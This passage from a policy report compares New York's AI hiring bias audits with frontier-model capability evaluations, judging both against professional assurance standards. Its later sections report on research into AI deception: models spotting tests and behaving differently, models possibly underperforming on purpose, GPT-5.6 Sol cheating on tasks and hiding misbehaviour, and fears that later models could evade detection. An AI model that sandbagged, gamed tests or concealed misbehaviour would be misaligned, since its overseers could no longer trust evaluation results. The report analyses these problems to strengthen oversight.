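In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, which turned up two more audits.

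Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give applicants. Only 11 employers with open jobs in the city had published both.

The evidence doesn't show that the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover it. The rules apply only if the software replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does either. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

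The published results were very good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect that employers with bad results keep them private. They found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas and did not reply when asked about it.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Their results seem much worse than those of Wright and colleagues, since 53% of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, whereas Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, and a single low ratio among 23 puts an audit in the 53%. Small groups can also produce low ratios by chance. In the city's illustration, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio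 of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

Missing data are a bigger problem than chance. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants were the majority. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. In the earlier example of 400 men and 300 women, suppose that another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 60 women out of 400, and the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.50. If it selected them all instead, women become the most selected group, at 40%, and the men's ratio falls to 0.75.

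Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios that could be checked might really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the share falls to 28%. That assumption is more plausible, but even 28% is far too high for a reader to take the published ratios at face value.

A few audits had little connection with real hiring. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores don't differ systematically between men and women, so the resulting ratio is close to 1 whatever the tool does. An assurance practitioner would have to reject this evidence because it is irrelevant to the tool.

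### What auditors and the state found

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the new audit market and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers worked out among themselves what the terms meant in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that the researchers could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

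The auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. Employers usually rent these tools, and the vendor holds the software and its training data, but the law makes the employer responsible for the audit. An assurance practitioner who couldn't get the data she needed might have to qualify her conclusion, but New York bias auditors don't give one.

Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. These are recollections from a small group that sells audits, so they don't show how common it is to withhold one. But they fit what Wright and colleagues suspected from the published ratios, and an employer can easily withhold an audit. The client controls publication almost as completely as a developer with a right to block an evaluator's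 report.

The city did little to stop this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

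Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and DCWP agreed to adopt most of them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it would not make them more informative, because an employer can comply fully even if the ratio is calculated from poor data.

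### A bias audit built on assurance lines

Some bias auditors have tried to do more than the law requires. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues (2024) say that auditing AI for compliance and assurance lacks defined norms and standard practices. They propose a "criterion audit", modelled partly on financial auditing, in which an outside auditor examines evidence against criteria fixed in advance and reaches a conclusion on them. They then derive criteria for New York's law. One co-author, Shea Brown, is from BABL AI, which produced 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

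A criterion audit mainly adds a reason to check the numbers before calculating a ratio from them. Suppose one criterion is that the employer has included every applicant the tool assessed during the year. The vendor gives the auditor records for 700 people, but the employer's own application system lists 760. Under the city's rules, the auditor could calculate a ratio of 0.67 from the 700 records and stop there. In a criterion audit, she has to find out why the other 60 are missing, and if nobody can explain it, she cannot conclude that the employer met the criterion.

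Lam and colleagues also want the audit to give people assurance about how well an organisation governs its algorithms. Auditing governance covers more than the ratio and could reveal, for instance, that nobody at the company is responsible for acting on a bad result. But as with the EU's platform audits, there is a risk that auditors will check procedures instead of outcomes because procedures are easier to check.

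A favourable conclusion in a bias audit can also mislead because the city sets no minimum ratio. A company could meet every requirement in the law with a ratio of 0.67, and a reader who hears that its tool has "passed an audit" will probably think the tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have passed its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. Clients may have kept any failures private, but a reader who sees only the passes cannot tell how demanding the auditor is.

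The criterion audit comes closer to an assurance engagement than anything New York requires, because the auditor tests evidence and reaches a conclusion. But auditors choose whether to work this way, and a client who finds it too expensive can lawfully buy an audit that only calculates the figures New York requires. Lam and colleagues also accept that AI auditing has only begun to develop the quality safeguards that financial auditing has.

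### Bias and capability testing compared

The bias audit in this table is the minimum that New York requires. The capability evaluation is the kind that METR carried out on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Part of the checklist | Bias audit | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | An outside auditor reports on the tool, but the employer decides in practice whether anyone sees the result | An outside evaluator publishes its findings, but the developer controls access and may be able to block some conclusions |
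| Criteria | The city fixes the formula and sets no passing score | The developer usually writes the threshold, and evaluators choose their own measures |
| Evidence | Records of past decisions, often with missing data that the auditor need not investigate | Tests that the evaluator designs and runs, with results that depend heavily on method |
| Conclusion | A table of ratios, with no opinion required | A judgement about risk, at no stated level of assurance |
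| Professional standards | A legal definition of independence and little else | The evaluator's own policies |
| Liability | The city can fine the employer but not the auditor | The evaluator accepts none |

Bias testing is clearly ahead of dangerous-capability evaluation only in its criteria. Two auditors with the same complete data on 700 applicants should get the same ratio, and if they don't, the city could fix the problem by clarifying a definition. By contrast, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, and no regulator has prescribed the right way to treat it.

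Capability evaluators do better than bias auditors on evidence and conclusions. METR noticed the cheating and told readers not to trust its figures, whereas a bias auditor could comply fully with New York's rules without examining the software or asking whether the data made sense. But the bias auditor has something easier to measure. Her ratio describes how a tool treated people who had already applied, while METR was trying to find out what a model could do if someone tried hard to draw out its abilities.

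Bias audits would therefore be easier than capability evaluations to turn into assurance engagements. New York could require auditors to test the completeness of the data and sign an opinion under a named professional standard, and accountants already know how to do both. The same changes would improve a capability evaluation, but the practitioner would still need to know which results count as dangerous.

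## Whether there are agreed criteria for dangerous capabilities

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability and published its report in March 2024, well before the current models existed. Commenters in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) were divided on whether independent audits were possible without agreed criteria for every part of the job. Some were frustrated after decades of self-regulation by technology companies. Others warned that auditors would just tick boxes, or that companies would engage in "audit-washing", using weak criteria to make a system look better than it is.

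NTIA thought auditors should at least be able to check a company's claims about its system's performance and limitations, and about its own controls. For broader judgements of whether a system was trustworthy, it wanted standardised, transparent and repeatable methods. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a companion chapter, cites advice from ForHumanity, which writes audit schemes for AI. ForHumanity advised that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, they should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions.

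The thresholds that developers publish are more precise than "too dangerous to release", but they leave more to judgment than a criterion such as "solves fewer than 20 of 100 named hacking tasks", which a model either meets or doesn't.

### Two thresholds tested as criteria

ISAE 3000 allows specially developed criteria, so it does not rule out a developer's own threshold. As Brown points out, most criteria for AI today are specially developed. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their thresholds, so the intended users can see them. The remaining question is whether the thresholds are suitable.

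OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Both involve "hardened", or well-defended, targets. One is to find and write working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The model must do this for flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

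Anthropic's CB-2 level concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The table tests both thresholds against the five characteristics of suitable criteria.

| Characteristic | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Anthropic's CB-2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Good: anyone who runs a power grid or a bank would want to know | Good: governments would want to know |
| Completeness | Doubtful: no limit on time, money or attempts, and no mention of poorly defended targets | Doubtful: leaves out help with known weapons, so it needs a lower threshold beside it |
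| Reliability | Weak near the boundary: people can disagree about "many", "hardened" and "human intervention" | Weak near the boundary: people can disagree about how new a weapon has to be |
| Neutrality | OpenAI wrote it and can rewrite it | Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it |
| Understandability | A lay reader can get the gist, though not the point about severity levels | Easy to grasp in outline, much harder to apply |

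Reliability is the most serious problem. Suppose two practitioners read the same records of a test in which a model attacked 20 hardened systems and produced working exploits for six. In two of those six attacks, an engineer had to restart a crashed tool. One practitioner decides that six is "many" and that restarting a tool isn't human intervention, so she puts the model at the Critical level. The other counts the restarts as human intervention, discounts those two attacks, decides that four is not "many", and puts the model below Critical. Both have read the evidence correctly and worked carefully.

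The IAASB asks only for reasonably consistent results, so some disagreement about borderline cases is acceptable. If the model had broken into all 20 systems unaided, both practitioners would have called it Critical. But a developer is most likely to need an outside opinion when the answer is in doubt, which is when the wording is least useful.

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra was at first a doubtful case and later a clear one. On 7 August 2026, based on its own evaluations and experts' assessments, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model was at the Critical level. If OpenAI had asked a practitioner that day to confirm that Astra was *below* Critical, the practitioner could hardly have given a clean conclusion. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that after more evaluations it believed the model met the Critical threshold. Astra was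 the first model it had placed at that level.

OpenAI's explanation of the designation is looser than its definition of the level. The explanation says that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The definition allows no human intervention and requires the systems to be critical ones. The system card for the release (OpenAI, 2026) also refers to "the right tools and access". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* describes a model that can do the work "independently", which is closer to the definition. Plain-language summaries are usually looser than the rules they summarise, and Astra may meet every version. But a model that needed a person to correct it once an hour would satisfy the explanation and arguably fail the definition,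 so a practitioner would need to know which one she was applying.

Readers have more reason to want an independent check when a developer places its own model below a threshold than above it, because a developer that places its model above one is at least accepting stricter safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced actors significant uplift, meaning help beyond what they could do without the model, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

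These two findings are compatible, because a model might save an expert team a lot of work on a known pathogen but be of little use for designing a new one. A practitioner who checked Anthropic's judgement would still need to know how new a weapon must be to count as novel. Biologists might disagree about whether a known virus altered to escape existing vaccines is a novel weapon or a modified old one. If a model could help with that virus but with nothing newer, the practitioner's conclusion could depend on which biologist she had hired.

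Anthropic may well have been right about Mythos 5. But before accepting the job, the practitioner should ask Anthropic for a written definition of novelty, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and make it available to the report's readers. OpenAI could state how many systems are "many" and list the kinds of help that count as intervention. Like New York's formula for the impact ratio, such definitions would make answers more consistent but wouldn't show that the threshold is in the right place.

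ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns that criteria can suit one set of readers and not another. This is probably the fairest view of the two thresholds. They work fairly well as internal warnings, because a company's staff can discuss doubtful cases and err on the side of caution. An outsider who has to sign an opinion for strangers needs much more exact wording.

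### When the developer can rewrite the threshold

Neutrality is hard to guarantee when the company under examination can change the criteria, and both companies revised their policies in 2026.

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks from its models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

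Dropping the pledge changed what Anthropic had promised to do about a dangerous model but not how anyone would test for one, so it didn't make any model look safer in a test. An auditor asked only about the model's capabilities could ignore the change, but one asked whether Anthropic had kept its promises would have to consider it, because conduct that would have broken the old policy might comply with the new one.

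OpenAI's revision came at a more awkward time, because the company was using its rules to judge the same model that had prompted it to revise them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. This was eleven days after OpenAI had said it could not rule out that level and two weeks before it made the designation. There is no sign that OpenAI revised the rules to get a better result, since it went on to place Astra at the Critical level. It also accepted new monitoring that, by Constantin's account, adds about 20% to its computing costs.

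Developers have good reasons to revise these documents. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the capabilities it describes. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that OpenAI called the risk thresholds in that version "speculative" and expected to keep refining them. They add that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Under such a rule, an unacceptable model could become acceptable because a competitor released a riskier one.

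The profession has some ways to handle changing criteria. A practitioner can state in her report which version of a threshold she used and its date. If the developer changes the threshold during the work, she can apply both versions and report both results, much as a company that changes an accounting policy generally restates the previous year's figures. The IAASB forbids her to accept a change in the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification, and if she accepts a change, she may not disregard the evidence she already has. The board also thinks an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to select the criteria. A developer could consult governments and large customers before it revises a threshold, though it would still make the final decision.

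With these precautions, a published and dated threshold may be neutral enough for a single engagement, but it is a poor basis for comparing conclusions from one year to the next.

### Whether the company followed its own framework

An auditor could be asked whether a model is below a threshold, or whether the company did what it promised in its own safety framework. Most of the difficulties so far concern the first question. Homewood and colleagues, who include Brundage and a member of METR's staff, instead propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent party assesses whether a developer has complied with its own framework. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

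Suppose a developer has promised to finish its cybersecurity tests before it releases a model, and to have a named executive approve the results. A reviewer gets the test logs, the approval and the release date. If the developer released the model on 1 March and finished the tests on 3 March, it broke its promise. The reviewer can conclude this without knowing whether the model could attack a power grid, and another reviewer with the same records would almost certainly agree.

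Whether a company has kept its promises is easier to examine than whether its model has a dangerous capability, because it is about what the company has already done. The IAASB expects evidence about the future to be less objective than evidence about the past. A capability isn't exactly in the future, but it is hypothetical, since the evaluator wants to know what a model could do if somebody tried hard enough. Promises also break down into the kind of yes-or-no questions that ForHumanity recommended.

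Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess compliance with a framework. The reviewer can apply the framework as written, which takes little work, but she must interpret every vague phrase. She can translate it into a list of controls, such as "an executive approves the test results before release", and check each one. Or she can translate it into a set of processes and judge whether each has reached a target level of maturity. The list of controls looks the most promising for an assurance engagement because reviewers are least likely to disagree when using it.

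They also suggest three versions of the whole review, ranging from one a company could easily arrange to one whose reviewers would be hard to fool.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the field |
| Information | How the company says it governs itself, for example organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of how procedures work in practice, and technical systems |
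| Assessment | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders also get a summary | A summary report; key stakeholders also get the details |
| Effect of a failure | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until key areas comply |
| Timing | When convenient | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

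The minimalist version could not be an assurance engagement for the public, because outsiders would never see a conclusion. A company that announced only that KPMG had reviewed its framework would benefit from KPMG's reputation without disclosing KPMG's findings. The comprehensive version could qualify if the reviewer also followed the profession's rules and published a proper conclusion.

Homewood and colleagues put accounting firms first in every version because of their experience with compliance work, but rate their expertise in AI as low. They rate evaluation firms such as METR high on AI and low on compliance reviews, so they like the idea of pairing the two kinds of firm. A firm that also sells evaluations to the developer would have a conflict of interest, and they advise companies to avoid reviewers who provide other paid services.

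Vague promises also make compliance hard to assess. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy at the time, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions. No reviewer could find a breach of that promise, because the company complies whether or not it asks an expert. Homewood and colleagues recommend if-then commitments, which would name the circumstances in which the company has to consult somebody. Until companies write them, a reviewer may have to report that she cannot determine whether the company complied with some of its promises. She could list the ones that need clearer wording.

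Another difficulty, which better drafting won't remove, is that many of the promises in a safety framework depend on a threshold. If a developer promises to restrict access to any model that reaches the Critical level, unrestricted access is a breach only if the model is at that level. A reviewer can confirm that the company ran its tests, considered the results and recorded a decision. To say whether the decision was correct, she must again interpret words like "many" and "hardened". Frontier Model Forum members typically assess a model's capabilities and then the safeguards meant to contain them, and a reviewer could verify that both assessments took place without endorsing either result.

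A company can also keep all its promises and still be unsafe, because it wrote them itself. Homewood and colleagues leave this problem to a separate "adequacy review", in which somebody judges whether the framework and the company's way of applying it are good enough for the risks. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, complained to NTIA that certifications generally show only whether a developer followed a set of guidelines, usually written by the company or its industry. The same complaint would apply to a favourable compliance review. Such a review would still be useful, because outsiders currently have little way of telling whether these companies keep their word, but it would provide very little evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous.

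### Attempts at shared criteria

A threshold set by a developer is not presumed suitable, as established criteria are. Several groups are working on common rules for evaluations, but most of that work concerns how to run a test, not which results indicate a dangerous capability.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside organisations that test models, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The conditions cover the evaluator's access, independence and transparency. They concern the parties and the evidence in an assurance engagement rather than the criteria, so two evaluators could both meet them and still disagree about whether a model had reached the Critical level.

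Governments are also writing guidance. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now focuses on the science of measurement. Better measurement would help practitioners agree on what a model did in a test, but they would still need to know how to classify the result.

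In the United States, NIST has proposed a first draft of a standard for testing and evaluating AI, which it would then hand to the international standards bodies. The draft is deliberately general. Because methods are changing so quickly, NIST does not expect to prescribe particular ones or go into technical detail, and it wants to help people design tests that suit their own systems. That is sensible, but a practitioner could not use such a standard to decide whether a model can help with a novel weapon.

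The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The final version, from July 2025, names four kinds of risk that developers of the most powerful models have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This gives developers partly shared criteria, because it specifies what an assessment must cover. But each developer still defines its own levels of risk and explains why it considers them acceptable, so two companies could accept different levels of risk and both follow the Code.

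Without shared criteria, auditors will have to write their own. Brown says this happened in the EU's audits of online platforms, where each firm based its tests on the text of the law and its own view of what was sufficient. He is optimistic that AI can get past this stage, because environmental auditing, cybersecurity assurance and sustainability reporting all needed a similar period of development. The comparison is encouraging for problems of measurement, since an expert committee could define a hardened system precisely enough for two practitioners to agree on what counts. But someone must also decide how many of those systems a model may be able to break into before its developer has to withhold it. That is a decision about how much risk other people should bear, and a committee of engineers or accountants has no special authority to make it.

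## Whether test results can support an auditor's opinion

Even if everyone agreed on how to read a threshold, a practitioner would still need sufficient appropriate evidence to say whether a model had reached it. In a capability test, the amount of evidence depends mostly on how many times the evaluators run the model, and its quality depends on how much those runs reveal about what the model could do for someone dangerous.

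### How many runs are enough

Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a test server 30 times and it fails every time. Its true success rate might be zero. It might also be 2%, since a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row more than half the time. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The evaluators want the highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time:

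(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs, p is about 9.5%, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the model succeeds no more often than that.

| Runs, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Auditors use the same calculation when they sample transactions. If the cement company's auditor checks 59 fuel invoices and finds that a manager approved every one, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the year's invoices lack approval. She would need to check 93 invoices to reach the same conclusion if one of them lacked approval.

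A company can tolerate a few unapproved invoices, but a low success rate may still be dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A practitioner would need more than 28,000 test runs without a success to be 95% confident that an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of ever succeeding. That many runs is feasible for short questions but very expensive for long hacking tasks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed up to 32 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each attempt.

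The formula also requires the runs to be a fair sample of whatever the conclusion covers. The auditor can draw her invoices from a complete list for the year, but nobody has a complete list of the attacks people might try. Three hundred runs of one hacking task provide little information about other tasks, however well they measure that one. METR used 170 tasks to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the 95% confidence interval still ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, largely because a different selection of tasks might have given a different answer.

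Brown asks how many outputs make a sufficient sample. This question therefore has a straightforward answer only when the practitioner's conclusion is limited to a defined set of tasks. He also asks how random variation in a model's outputs should affect judgements of materiality, and the formula doesn't settle that.

### What more runs cannot fix

Extra runs make a measurement more precise, but they don't help if the evaluators have failed to draw out what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. More runs of that test would only have confirmed the 5%. Researchers on another project then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software through which it plans and uses tools. It exploited 71% of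 the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but any model could have the same problem.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have gotten a model to show everything it can do. This matters less when the risk is human misuse, because evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers can. Evaluators may have the advantage of a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights. The advantage also doesn't help much with the risk of a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no human has gotten it to show.

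METR made some sensible checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which gave much worse results than METR's, though it couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks. It also found that allowing more than 5 million tokens per attempt made only a modest difference. These checks make a gross underestimate of the model's capabilities less likely, but they can't rule out a better method that METR hadn't thought of.

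The tasks may also be poor substitutes for the dangerous ones. Evaluators can't ask a model to attack a working power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer and usually simpler. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability that the proxy tests. A test that requires a model to write an attack from scratch could miss the danger if a real attacker would ask the model to adapt one from the internet.

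Proxies can also exaggerate what a model can do. METR notes that AI agents able to solve hour-long coding problems have made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Some tasks are also faulty. When METR left out seven that it considered problematic, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR thought the change was too small to affect its conclusion, and warned that the correction was biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

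Finally, the evaluators may have tested the wrong version, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Confirming that the tested version is the one on sale is only a partial solution. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

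### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a cement kiln undergoing an emissions inspection, AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and they sometimes behave differently as a result.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, from Apollo Research and the research training programme MATS. They gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

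A model that can recognise a transcript as a test won't necessarily behave differently when tested. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI looked more directly at behaviour when they tested training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the training made OpenAI's o3 scheme less but raised its rate of evaluation awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. If part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests, the training worked less well than it seemed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

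Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test checked whether agents respected warnings they came across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

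In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But awareness alone did not seem to affect performance. When Hsu and Arnesen simply told an agent that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a wrong one moved its performance substantially in opposite directions. Test runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

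Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a practitioner can't assume models always behave better in tests. If they did, she could treat a test result as a best case. An error whose direction she doesn't know is worse, because she can't allow for it. Hsu and Arnesen studied how models choose to behave, rather than the most they can do, but a similar mistake could affect a capability score. A model might mistake a hacking task for a test of whether it would refuse, and hold back.

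A model might also underperform deliberately. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, models could lower their scores on dangerous-capability tests, either on a person's instructions or by their own choice. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning and thought it unlikely, but described its own evidence as weak. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the level of American models within a few months.

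Evaluators with access to a model's internals can suppress the patterns that represent its awareness of a test, then run the test again. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic document reporting that this led to moderate increases in misaligned behaviour in one of Anthropic's models. Evaluators can also study real use, where test awareness is less of a problem, but as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't see users' private conversations. An assurance practitioner probably wouldn't accept confidentiality as a reason to leave out the best evidence, because accountants routinely examine confidential records. Real use also can't show the most a model could do for an attacker if no skilled attacker has tried it yet.

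### When the scoring decides the result

METR's treatment of cheating made much less difference to the time horizon it estimated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than to the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours) |
| Discarded | – | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
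| Counted as success | 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |

For the earlier model, METR said the difference would not change its conclusions, so an accountant would call it immaterial. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was so large that METR trusted none of the three figures. More runs would have helped only a little. If the model had kept cheating on the long tasks, METR would have collected more attempts that it didn't know how to count.

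A practitioner can't easily correct for cheating either, because its frequency depends on the test as well as the model. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. On a different test, by the security company Gray Swan, the figure for the same model was 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Both figures may be accurate for the situations they cover, but METR couldn't use either to decide how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes to believe.

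### "We found no evidence" and "the model cannot"

A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a well-defended server once without cheating, that proves it can. If it fails, the evaluators learn only that it failed with their tools, prompts and budget. Barnett and Thiergart therefore say that evaluations can give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

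"We found no evidence that the model can do this" describes a search, so its value depends on how hard the evaluators looked. A team could truthfully write that sentence after an afternoon of testing or after six months. "The model cannot do this" is a claim about every method anyone might use, including methods not yet invented.

The usual argument for releasing a model after tests find no dangerous capabilities is that it probably has none. This assumes that the evaluators thought of every relevant way to cause harm, chose tasks that a dangerous model would be able to do, and drew out the model's abilities adequately. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists these assumptions and proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify them, that outside experts review them, and that development be halted if the justifications are inadequate. Halting development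 is a much heavier consequence than an auditor can impose, but the list would suit an assurance engagement well, because a practitioner could examine each assumption and report which ones lacked support.

Clean results may also become harder to interpret as models improve. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think an ordinary pre-release test can show whether they had, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

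### What auditors do about similar problems

When only the client knows a fact, auditors ask for a written representation, and METR relied on similar assurances from OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI had shared any method known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these assurances were true and published a summary of them, stating, "We have not independently verified these statements".

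This is admirably open, but an assurance practitioner would also have to interview the engineers who worked on elicitation and ask for training records to support the statement about suppressed capabilities.

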